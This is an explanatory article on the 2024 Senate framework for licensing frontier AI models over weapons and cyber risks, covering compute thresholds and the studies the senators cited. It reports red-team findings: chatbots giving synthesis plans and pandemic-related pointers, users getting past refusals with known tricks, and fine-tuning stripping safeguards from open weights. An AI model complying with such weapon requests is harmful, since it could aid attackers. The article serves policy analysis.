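# The 2024 Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework for federal oversight of extreme AI risks

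## The concern about AI and weapons before April 2024

The Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks is a two-page proposal that four United States senators published on 16 April 2024. They wanted developers of the most capable future AI models to get a federal license before releasing them, to keep people from using AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. The four senators and a fifth, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, introduced a revised version as a bill on 19 December 2024. The bill, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, lapsed when the 118th Congress ended a few weeks later.

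### The senators and the working group

Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas were Republicans, Jack Reed of Rhode Island was a Democrat, and Angus King of Maine was an independent. Most of them came to AI through their work on national security. Reed chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. King chaired its Strategic Forces subcommittee and co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which develops cyber-defense policy for Congress, according to *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from the Office of Senator Angus King. Romney was the senior Republican on the Homeland Security subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight, which held one of the hearings the four later cited. Moran sat on the Intelligence Committee.

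The four senators attached the framework to a letter, which the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) posted in full, to the Senate's AI working group of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The working group was preparing a plan for AI legislation, which it would publish in May 2024, and the four senators asked it to include catastrophic weapons risks. They listed disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs as matters for other proposals. In 2023 Schumer had organized AI Insight Forums, at which outside experts briefed senators and their staff. The forum on 6 December 2023 dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and the four senators drew on a written statement submitted to it by Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

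The April 2024 document was a framework, which has no legal standing, describes in ordinary prose what a law might do, and can leave large choices open. MeriTalk described it as a discussion framework and "not yet a piece of formal legislation", and the senators wrote that they wanted to start a dialogue. A discussion draft uses statutory language but circulates for comment before anyone introduces it. A bill is a text that a member has formally introduced, which gives it a number and lets a committee take it up.

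### What Executive Order 14110 already required

Much of the senators' framework built on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed less than six months earlier, on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order called the models of concern "dual-use foundation models". It defined them as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples included models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

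Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require three kinds of report from the companies developing these models. Companies had to describe their current and planned training activities and how they protected them. They had to state who held the model weights, which are a model's learned parameters, and how they secured them. They also had to provide the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a system.

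Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single calculations on whole or floating-point numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data center. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days, so the two thresholds cover roughly the same class of developer.

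For foreign customers of American cloud companies, Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He ordered Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The senators' letter said that cloud providers "must report" such training runs. Strictly speaking, this was premature, because a proposed rule is not binding.

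These provisions all gave the government information, but none made a model's release depend on official consent, as the framework's license would have. The senators asked Congress for "a permanent framework", which could also be the basis for coordinating with other countries. They did not explain at length why it should be permanent, but two reasons can be inferred. First, an executive order can only use powers that Congress has already granted, and the senators pointed to testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to dangers from general-purpose models. Second, any later president can cancel an order by signing another, as happened to this one on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

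### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Licensing had already come up in the Senate in September 2023, when Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published their own one-page framework. They were the chair and the senior Republican of the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year, according to *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) on the law blog Inside Privacy.

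Blumenthal and Hawley's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), archived online in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit it. The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue, and would prevent AI companies from claiming protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for users' content. It also called for export controls against China and Russia, watermarks on deepfakes, and limits on AI products for children.

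Both proposals would require a license from a federal body, but they differ in most other respects. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license companies, taking into account how they ran their business, and meant to cover products already on the market. Romney and his colleagues wanted to license the release of individual models, exempted all models that already existed, and addressed only weapons and cyberattacks. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, calls their plan the first congressional framework to deal "exclusively" with extreme risks. The plan's narrow scope makes that claim accurate, but it would not be accurate without the word "exclusively".

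### Testimony and experiments behind the letter

Only a handful of the 28 footnotes in the senators' letter refer to experiments. Many of the others refer to official warnings from the Departments of Defense and State, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and others.

Much of the senators' argument relies on testimony from two hearings in September 2023. Rick Stevens, who directed computing and life-science research at Argonne National Laboratory, told the Senate energy committee on 7 September that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could in future develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat in secret. On 19 September Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, testified before the subcommittee on emerging threats. The senators took two points from his testimony. The first was that advanced models could help create extreme national security risks, and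 the second was that the government might not have the powers to respond to broadly capable ones. Stevens's warning and Alstott's first point were forecasts. Alstott's second point concerned the law in 2023, so it supports new legislation even for someone who doubts the first.

#### The chemistry agent

The experiments tested systems that already existed. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), from Carnegie Mellon University, described an "agent" built from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT. One model acted as a planner that could search the web, run calculations, look up the manuals of laboratory equipment and send instructions to a robot that handles liquids. When asked to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, the agent looked up the conditions, chose the reagents,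 worked out the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program failed at first because it misnamed a piece of equipment. The agent consulted the manual and corrected the name, and chemical analysis then found the intended products of both reactions.

The team also ran a small misuse test with 11 prompts asking for illegal drugs and chemical weapons agents. In four cases (36 percent), the AI agent produced a synthesis plan and searched for the documentation needed to execute it. It refused the other seven, five of them only after searching the web for more information about the substance. Boiko and colleagues thought a user could get around those refusals by rewording the request. They did not carry out any of the plans in the laboratory. The test therefore shows that an early GPT-4 system had weak safeguards, but not whether the plans would have worked or whether they gave a chemist or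 an amateur any information they could not have found in a library.

The senators quoted the preprint's conclusion that such systems "raise substantial concerns" about dual use, meaning use for harm as well as good. That conclusion was the researchers' judgment, not a measured result. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed account of the system, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, in *Nature* in December 2023.

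#### The classroom exercise

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, studied a case closer to what the senators feared, in which a person without training gets expert help. In a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three groups of three or four people without a life sciences background had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models. In that hour, the chatbots suggested four candidate viruses, outlined how scientists produce viruses from synthetic DNA, pointed to published protocols and to gaps in the screening of DNA orders, and advised that people who lack the skills can pay a contract laboratory. Two groups had to use known tricks to get past occasional refusals. The third group, whose members said they were worried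 about laboratory leaks, met no refusals.

From this exercise, Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs will make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. Their account of the exercise supports a weaker conclusion. They called it "a qualitative classroom exercise" without pre-registration or detailed records. They acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic, that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one if deliberately released, and that the chatbots had missed a major obstacle to making one of them. No comparison group worked with a search engine alone, so it is unclear how much the chatbots added to what participants could have found in an hour of searching. The paper also recommended that outside specialists evaluate every new LLM larger than GPT-3 for catastrophic biological risks before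 public release, and this advice may have mattered as much as its results. The framework also calls for evaluation before release, but with a far higher threshold.

#### The RAND red-team study

RAND ran the experiment that the classroom exercise lacked. The senators cited its interim report, in which Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) found that LLMs could generate concerning text but left the effect on real operations to future research. RAND released the final report on 25 January 2024, the date of its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, nearly twelve weeks before the senators sent their letter. Their footnote still cites the interim version, with a last-visited date of 18 December 2023.

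The final report is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. They recruited researchers to play malicious actors in 12 cells of three people each, and wrote four scenarios, including one with a doomsday cult and one with a private military company. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot labelled LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. Each cell had seven weeks to write an operational plan for a biological attack, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements over two days and scored them again.

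The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational feasibility scores (the square root of their product). This gives a plan that is strong on only one side a lower score than an ordinary average would. One LLM A cell scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The viability scores were as follows.

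| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Overall, the cells with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than those without. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about two times in three. No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what LLMs could assist with as of summer 2023, and that the troubling outputs mostly repeated what anyone could find online. They also noted that only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years involved a biological weapon.

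Twelve cells are few, however. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so that on a conventional test the data fit anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. That rules out a dramatic benefit from the chatbots and leaves room for a modest one. Differences between teams swamped differences between tools. An extra cell of people skilled at getting round chatbot safeguards wrote the best plan of all, at 5.24, but its chat logs showed that the biology came from diligent reading of academic papers. (Its score also skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans by more than half a point on average.)

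The null result also has more than one possible cause. LLM A refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers and often had to coax them out in small pieces. The study therefore partly measured the safeguards on two commercial products in 2023, not only the underlying models' capabilities. This matters for a licensing scheme that would judge models by their safeguards, because the result can be used to argue either that the safeguards of the time were already having some benefit or that nobody yet knew what the models would do without them.

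Another objection, raised by Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March, was that RAND had tested only the ability to write a plan, so concluding that chatbots do not increase the risk of an attack might overstate the results. Mouton and colleagues had themselves said that they left out the laboratory work, which they expected to be harder than the planning. OpenAI ran a similar test, with students among the participants, and found effects too small to be statistically significant. The company noted in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* that it had not tested whether anyone could physically make a weapon.

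#### What remained untested

The senators had already conceded that a dedicated person, especially one with expertise, could find much of the information online. They worried about a single tool that gathered it and let non-experts ask questions in plain language. The studies they cited offered little evidence on that narrower concern. RAND did add two cells whose members knew little about either biology or LLMs, and these scored 2.12 and 1.25 with a chatbot's help, among the lowest results in the study. But no such cell worked without a chatbot, so the scores cannot show whether the chatbot helped.

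There was even less evidence on the other dangers. For cyberattacks, the senators relied on the FBI director, the Department of Homeland Security and a few papers on malicious uses of chatbots. They had no controlled comparison like RAND's. Under the nuclear heading, they described one test, in which the writer Matt Korda got a chatbot to give instructions for a dirty bomb. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. It is a radiological weapon, a category the framework left out and the December bill added. Korda, too, noted that his first results were widely available online.

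These findings do not settle the case for the framework either way, because the senators proposed to regulate models that did not yet exist. Mouton and colleagues stated that they had not measured how far the LLMs of 2023 fell short of being useful to an attacker, and recommended watching later ones. A null result for those chatbots is weak evidence about much stronger successors, and an hour in a classroom is too little to support a forecast of catastrophe. The figures also do not apply to the models of 2026. Researchers have since studied how much LLMs help beginners, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which concerns biological work done on a computer rather than at the laboratory bench.

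## What the April 2024 framework proposed

The framework, in the copy posted by the Office of Senator Jack Reed, covers an AI model from the purchase of computer chips to the release of the finished product. The senators used "would" for duties they meant to impose and "could" or "potentially" for ideas they were less sure of. AGORA wrongly labels its plain-text copy, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as enacted.

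| Stage | Firm ("would") | Tentative ("could", "potentially") |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Sellers and renters of large amounts of computing hardware report large acquisitions or usage, and vet their customers | The cluster size in Executive Order 14110 as the reporting level |
| Development | Developers give notice before training, build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards | Developers report on how they did so |
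| Release | Developers undergo an evaluation and obtain a license, which comes in tiers | The examples of which models belong in which tier |
| Oversight | The oversight entity studies new risks and reports on them to Congress | Which of four candidate bodies gets the powers |

### Which models would count

The framework would have applied only to models "developed in the future" that met two conditions. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and the model had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

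The senators took the threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110 but left out the order's much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The framework would therefore have covered a specialist biology model only if its training used as much computation as that of the largest chatbots. No such model seems to have existed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, looked in 2025 for biology models above even 10^25 operations and found none. The clause on bioengineering would have applied to few models, if any, which is odd for a proposal that listed biological weapons first among the dangers.

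For language models, a common rule of thumb gives the amount of training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads during training. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The rule holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those are counted.

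Training a dense, general-purpose model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, just enough for the framework to cover it. Training it on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the framework would impose no duties on the company developing it, although hardly anyone could tell the two models apart.

Such a run would take 12 days on a cluster of the executive order's size if the chips ran at full theoretical speed. Real clusters are slower because chips break down and wait for data from one another. According to leaked figures cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At their rated speed, those chips could have done roughly three times the 2.1 × 10^25 operations that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. At a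 third of the theoretical speed, the imaginary company's run would take about five weeks.

A training run at the threshold would also be expensive, at about $100 million. That figure comes from scaling down, in proportion to computation, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took around 5 × 10^26 operations and 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of about $490 million, but warns that its inputs come from vague public statements. The senators promised in their letter not to bar new entrants to the industry, and they mostly kept that promise by setting the threshold at a level few new entrants could afford to reach.

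### Hardware and training

If the company rents its cluster from a cloud provider, the provider would have to identify the company, vet it and report its usage to the oversight entity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had worked out such a system in more detail, borrowing from banking rules. They noted that American cloud providers were not then required to verify who was using advanced AI chips. The providers already counted chip-hours for billing, though, and could convert them into operations. A provider can also cut off a suspicious customer at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back chips it has exported.

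Egan and Heim wanted the trigger to be the total number of operations, but the senators floated a speed, 10^20 operations per second. The company could therefore train a covered model without triggering a hardware report by using a cluster half as fast, which would take only twice as long, about ten weeks for the imaginary model. It could also split the work between providers, which is why Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate with each other and with the government. If the company built its own data center, the chip seller would report the purchase but would not know what the company later trained.

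The developer's own notice would fill much of that gap, because the company would have to tell the oversight entity about the model before starting the training run. It would not need permission, and nothing in the framework would let the government stop a training run. The senators also did not address the case of a company that plans to train on 16 trillion tokens, then decides to continue because it likes the results.

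During development, the company would have to build in safeguards against the four extreme risks. The senators did not specify methods, but a developer today might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, leave certain material out of the training data, or monitor what users ask. The company would also have to meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or early leaks of the model.

Reporting on these measures is the only developer duty that the senators proposed tentatively, using the word "could". The reporting matters because without it, the oversight entity would hear from the company just before training began and might hear nothing more until the company had spent its $100 million and applied for a license. An official who thought the safeguards inadequate would then have had no earlier chance to object.

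### The tiered license

The company would have to submit the model for evaluation and obtain a license before releasing it. The evaluation could consider only whether the model had "sufficient safeguards" against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear misuse. Officials could not refuse a license on the grounds that the model was biased or likely to put people out of work.

The license would also determine how widely the company could share the model. In the senators' examples, a low-risk model could be licensed for open-source deployment, in which anyone can download the weights and run or alter the model, while a riskier model could be licensed for "vetted customers or limited public use".

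In the low-risk case, evaluators find that the hypothetical model gives someone seeking a weapon no more help than a library would, even with its safeguards removed. The company gets an open license and publishes the weights, after which it has no control over them.

Suppose the same model is also very good at finding flaws in software. It refuses when a stranger asks it to attack a hospital's network, but skilled testers get around the refusals. The oversight entity might license the model for use only by cybersecurity firms whose identity the developer has verified. The developer would keep the weights on its own servers, where it could watch for abuse and close accounts. The entity might also allow a limited public version with stronger filters. The senators did not mention denying a license outright, although a licensing requirement would have little effect if the entity could not do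 so.

The evaluation looks at a model's safeguards, while the tiers depend on its risk. This is consistent for a model that stays on the company's servers, because users meet the model with its safeguards in place. For an open release, however, evaluating the safeguards can understate the risk. MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, pointed this out in a comment sent to Romney's office on 17 May 2024. Developers often make a model refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short further round of training. Anyone who has the weights can undo this quickly and cheaply with more fine-tuning, so MIRI advised treating a model with public weights as if it had no safety fine-tuning. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent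 of the computation of the original training. An evaluator who read the framework literally could give an open model credit for refusals that its first users would remove.

Few open models would have faced this test at first. Almost half of the large models in Epoch AI's data up to 2024 had downloadable weights, but most of those had been trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, a hundred to a thousand times less than the threshold. Even Llama 3.1-405B, the largest open model Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

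### The debate over the threshold

Training computation is a practical legal trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when the framework's first duties apply. A model's capabilities, as MIRI acknowledged, are unknown until after training. Computation is also easy to measure objectively, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites in favor of thresholds. It also singles out a small group of companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry is low.

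Computation is a proxy for danger, and it can be a poor one. The table below lists estimates from several Epoch publications beside a measure of capability from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines 1,324 test results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale for both model capability and benchmark difficulty. A model scores about 50 percent on any benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

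| Model | Estimated training operations | Relative to 10^26 | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 0.3 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Probably below 1 | 2.65 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 1.5 | 2.26 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | Not listed |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | 5 | 2.51 |

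The threshold excluded existing models, as the senators said it would. GPT-4, the strongest named model in the experiments they cited, was trained with about a fifth of that compute. The first model that Epoch AI placed above the threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, ten months after the framework. Epoch later named Grok 4 as the largest training run known at the time.

But models trained with more computation are not always more capable. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4, though it was probably trained with less than a seventh of the computation. On these estimates, Grok 4 would have needed a license and GPT-5 would not. The scores come from general tests, many of them in mathematics and coding, and do not measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Still, a threshold that covers the weaker general-purpose model but not the stronger one is hard to defend.

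Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new post-training methods. Developers used to spend about 100 times more computation on pre-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, than on post-training, which refines the result. Around September 2024, researchers found that extra post-training could teach models to reason through problems at length. Epoch roughly estimates that this let developers cut pre-training about tenfold with no loss of performance. OpenAI used the new methods on a smaller model because a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more time and computation than it could spare. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation, which would put them under about 6.3 × 10^25 operations. Epoch expected the trend to reverse, with GPT-6 using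 more computation than GPT-4.5.

These figures are outsiders' guesses. Where a company had disclosed too little, Epoch estimated the figure from benchmark scores. When it checked this method against models with known figures, the average error was a factor of 2.2, which would be enough to move GPT-4.5 across the threshold. A regulator under the framework would have had better data, since developers and cloud providers know their own usage.

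A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it gets after training. Several scores in the table come from versions that take extra time to reason before answering, and a training threshold does not count that time. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds are still a useful first screen but cannot govern what happens to a model afterward. AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism applies more strongly to a threshold used as the sole test than to one that only selects models for a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe this second use as an "initial filter". The framework's use of a threshold is close to this, because the license itself would depend on an evaluation. However, a model below the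 10^26 threshold would never be evaluated.

#### MIRI's objection

MIRI also noted that as training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. It estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months and concluded that the threshold would probably have to come down over time.

The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a model of how performance depends on computation and the year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months.

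Starting from April 2024, the amount of computation that buys what 10^26 operations bought then is

10^26 × 2^(−m/8)

after m months. By December 2024 it had fallen to 5 × 10^25. By October 2025 it was about 2.1 × 10^25, the same as Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and by April 2026 it was 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the original. The confidence interval leaves a wide range around that last figure, from about 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25.

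Most later estimates of the rate are higher, and they vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reported gains somewhat higher than the earlier work but broadly consistent with it. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, then gave a personal best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly fall for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the results.

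| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | Computation in April 2026 equal to 10^26 in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end of Ho's range | 2× | 12 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| MIRI, comment of May 2024 | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 1 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, December 2025, low figure | 16× | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, December 2025, high figure | 60× | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

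The bottom rows are the least reliable. One common method, which MIRI also used, is to draw a line through the models that reached a given score with the least computation. Ho notes that such lines are often based on only a handful of points. Some of the gain may come from better data, including text that larger models wrote, and some from developers tuning their models to the tests.

The fall may also not be smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use. The change helped big training runs much more than small ones. If that pattern holds generally, a developer with little hardware gains less from new methods than the averages suggest, and progress may stall for years and then jump. But the experiments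 used at most 10^18 operations, a hundred million times fewer than the threshold, so it is uncertain whether the finding applies to models near the threshold.

MIRI was right about the direction. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a developer in April 2026 could get the ability that once took 10^26 operations with about a quarter of the computation and stay outside the framework. Lowering the threshold would help, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous models may eventually need so little computation that people can train them on small clusters that no government monitors, and at that stage no threshold would work.

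#### A threshold under review

In the framework, the senators wrote that the 10^26 threshold would be "reevaluated on a regular basis" as technology advanced, and in their letter they made the same promise about the requirements in general.

The senators did not say who would change the threshold, how often, or by what test. MIRI wanted the regulator to have the power to update it quickly, and eventually to replace it with thresholds based directly on what models can do. Executive Order 14110 had already required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. In the European Union, the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. If every change needed an act of Congress, the threshold would probably lag badly. Even with yearly reviews, a threshold meant to track a constant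 level of ability would be nearly three times too high just before the next review at MIRI's original rate, and ten times too high at Ho's.

Regular review could equally raise the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with a range for 2030 of 61 to 528 depending on investment and competition. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold. The hardware trend also supports raising it. Lee's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) calculated that one site could complete that many in a month, equivalent to about one run at the threshold each week.

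Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch any model that could help a terrorist build a weapon, it has to fall as that ability takes less computing power to achieve. If it is meant to cover only the few developers at the frontier, it has to rise as they advance. The senators wanted to do both, and wrote of "only the most advanced" models and also of four specific dangers. In 2024 a single threshold could serve both aims because the most advanced models were the only plausible source of those dangers, but that becomes less true as older abilities take less computing power to reproduce.

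### What the framework left open

The largest gap was the standard for the license, because the senators did not say what would make safeguards "sufficient" or a model's risk "low". The framework is compatible with a rule against any dangerous output, which the chatbots that RAND tested would have failed, or a rule against significant extra help beyond the internet, which they would probably have passed.

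The framework also had no rule for counting operations. Epoch's figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to copy the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the computation, according to Ho. If the larger model's training counted toward the total, many small models would need a license. If it did not, a company could release smaller copies of a huge model without a license. The huge model would not need one either if the company kept it in-house, because the license applied only to release.

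A regulator would also have to decide whether a company needs a new license when it improves a licensed model. Epoch counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one model because they share the same main training run. A regulator who did the same would miss some of the largest recent gains in ability, which came from post-training. But requiring a new license for every update might mean reviewing the same product many times a year.

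The senators set no deadline for a decision. A company that has spent $100 million on a model loses money each month it waits while its rivals keep working, so a long enough delay would amount to a refusal. The senators also provided no appeal for a company that disagreed with its tier. Courts can usually review federal agencies' decisions, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's commercial life. They listed no penalties for training without notice, failing to vet a customer, or releasing a model without a license. Even the firmly worded duties would have needed all of these provisions before anyone could enforce them.

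Better drafting could not have solved the problem that openly released models cannot be recalled. If testers found a new danger in a model that ran only on the company's servers, the oversight entity could tell the company to restrict it or switch it off. Once the weights are public, other people have copies, and revoking the license would only stop the company from distributing more. Evaluators would therefore have to judge the model correctly before release, including what users might later get it to do with methods not yet invented. A cautious regulator could license a model for vetted customers first and for open release only after some months of use. The framework would have allowed this, but the senators did not ask for it.

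## Four places to put the authority

The framework did not settle who would evaluate models before release, a job that would have required sound judgment on difficult technical questions. In the text posted by the Office of Senator Jack Reed, the senators named four candidates for the oversight entity: a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, and a new agency. They gave each a few lines and did not rank them.

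In April 2024, no federal body had the power to issue a release license. Whichever of the four options Congress chose, it would have had to create that power and the penalties to enforce it. The options differed in the staff, laboratories, and access to classified information they would have, and in how independent they would be of the White House and the industry.

### A committee modeled on CFIUS

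CFIUS examines foreign purchases of American businesses, along with some smaller investments and land deals, for national security risks. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it. The other eight members are the Secretaries of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor take part without a vote.

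Companies usually choose whether to tell CFIUS about a deal. They have a reason to, because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor" from later action, while CFIUS can review an unreported deal at any time. They must report some deals, such as those in which a foreign government gains a substantial interest in a business with critical technology. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which takes longer.

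After a full notice, Treasury and a second agency lead a 45-day review, using a threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence. If they find an unresolved risk, the case moves to an investigation of up to 45 more days, which CFIUS can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. CFIUS can clear a deal on conditions, usually in a mitigation agreement with the companies. Only the President can permanently block a deal, and he must do so within 15 days of getting the case. He must first find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security and conclude that no other law deals adequately with the danger.

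Presidents have used this power against 11 deals since 1990, and two of those orders never took full effect. The committee has most of its influence before a deal reaches the president. In 2025 it reviewed 207 notices and adopted mitigation measures for 25 of them. In seven cases, the companies gave up the deal after failing to resolve the committee's concerns or refusing its terms.

#### What carries over to AI models

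Few people seem to have argued at length for a CFIUS-like body. ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, mentions the idea only in a footnote, as one alternative to the regulator it proposes. The comparison below is therefore mostly inference from how CFIUS operates.

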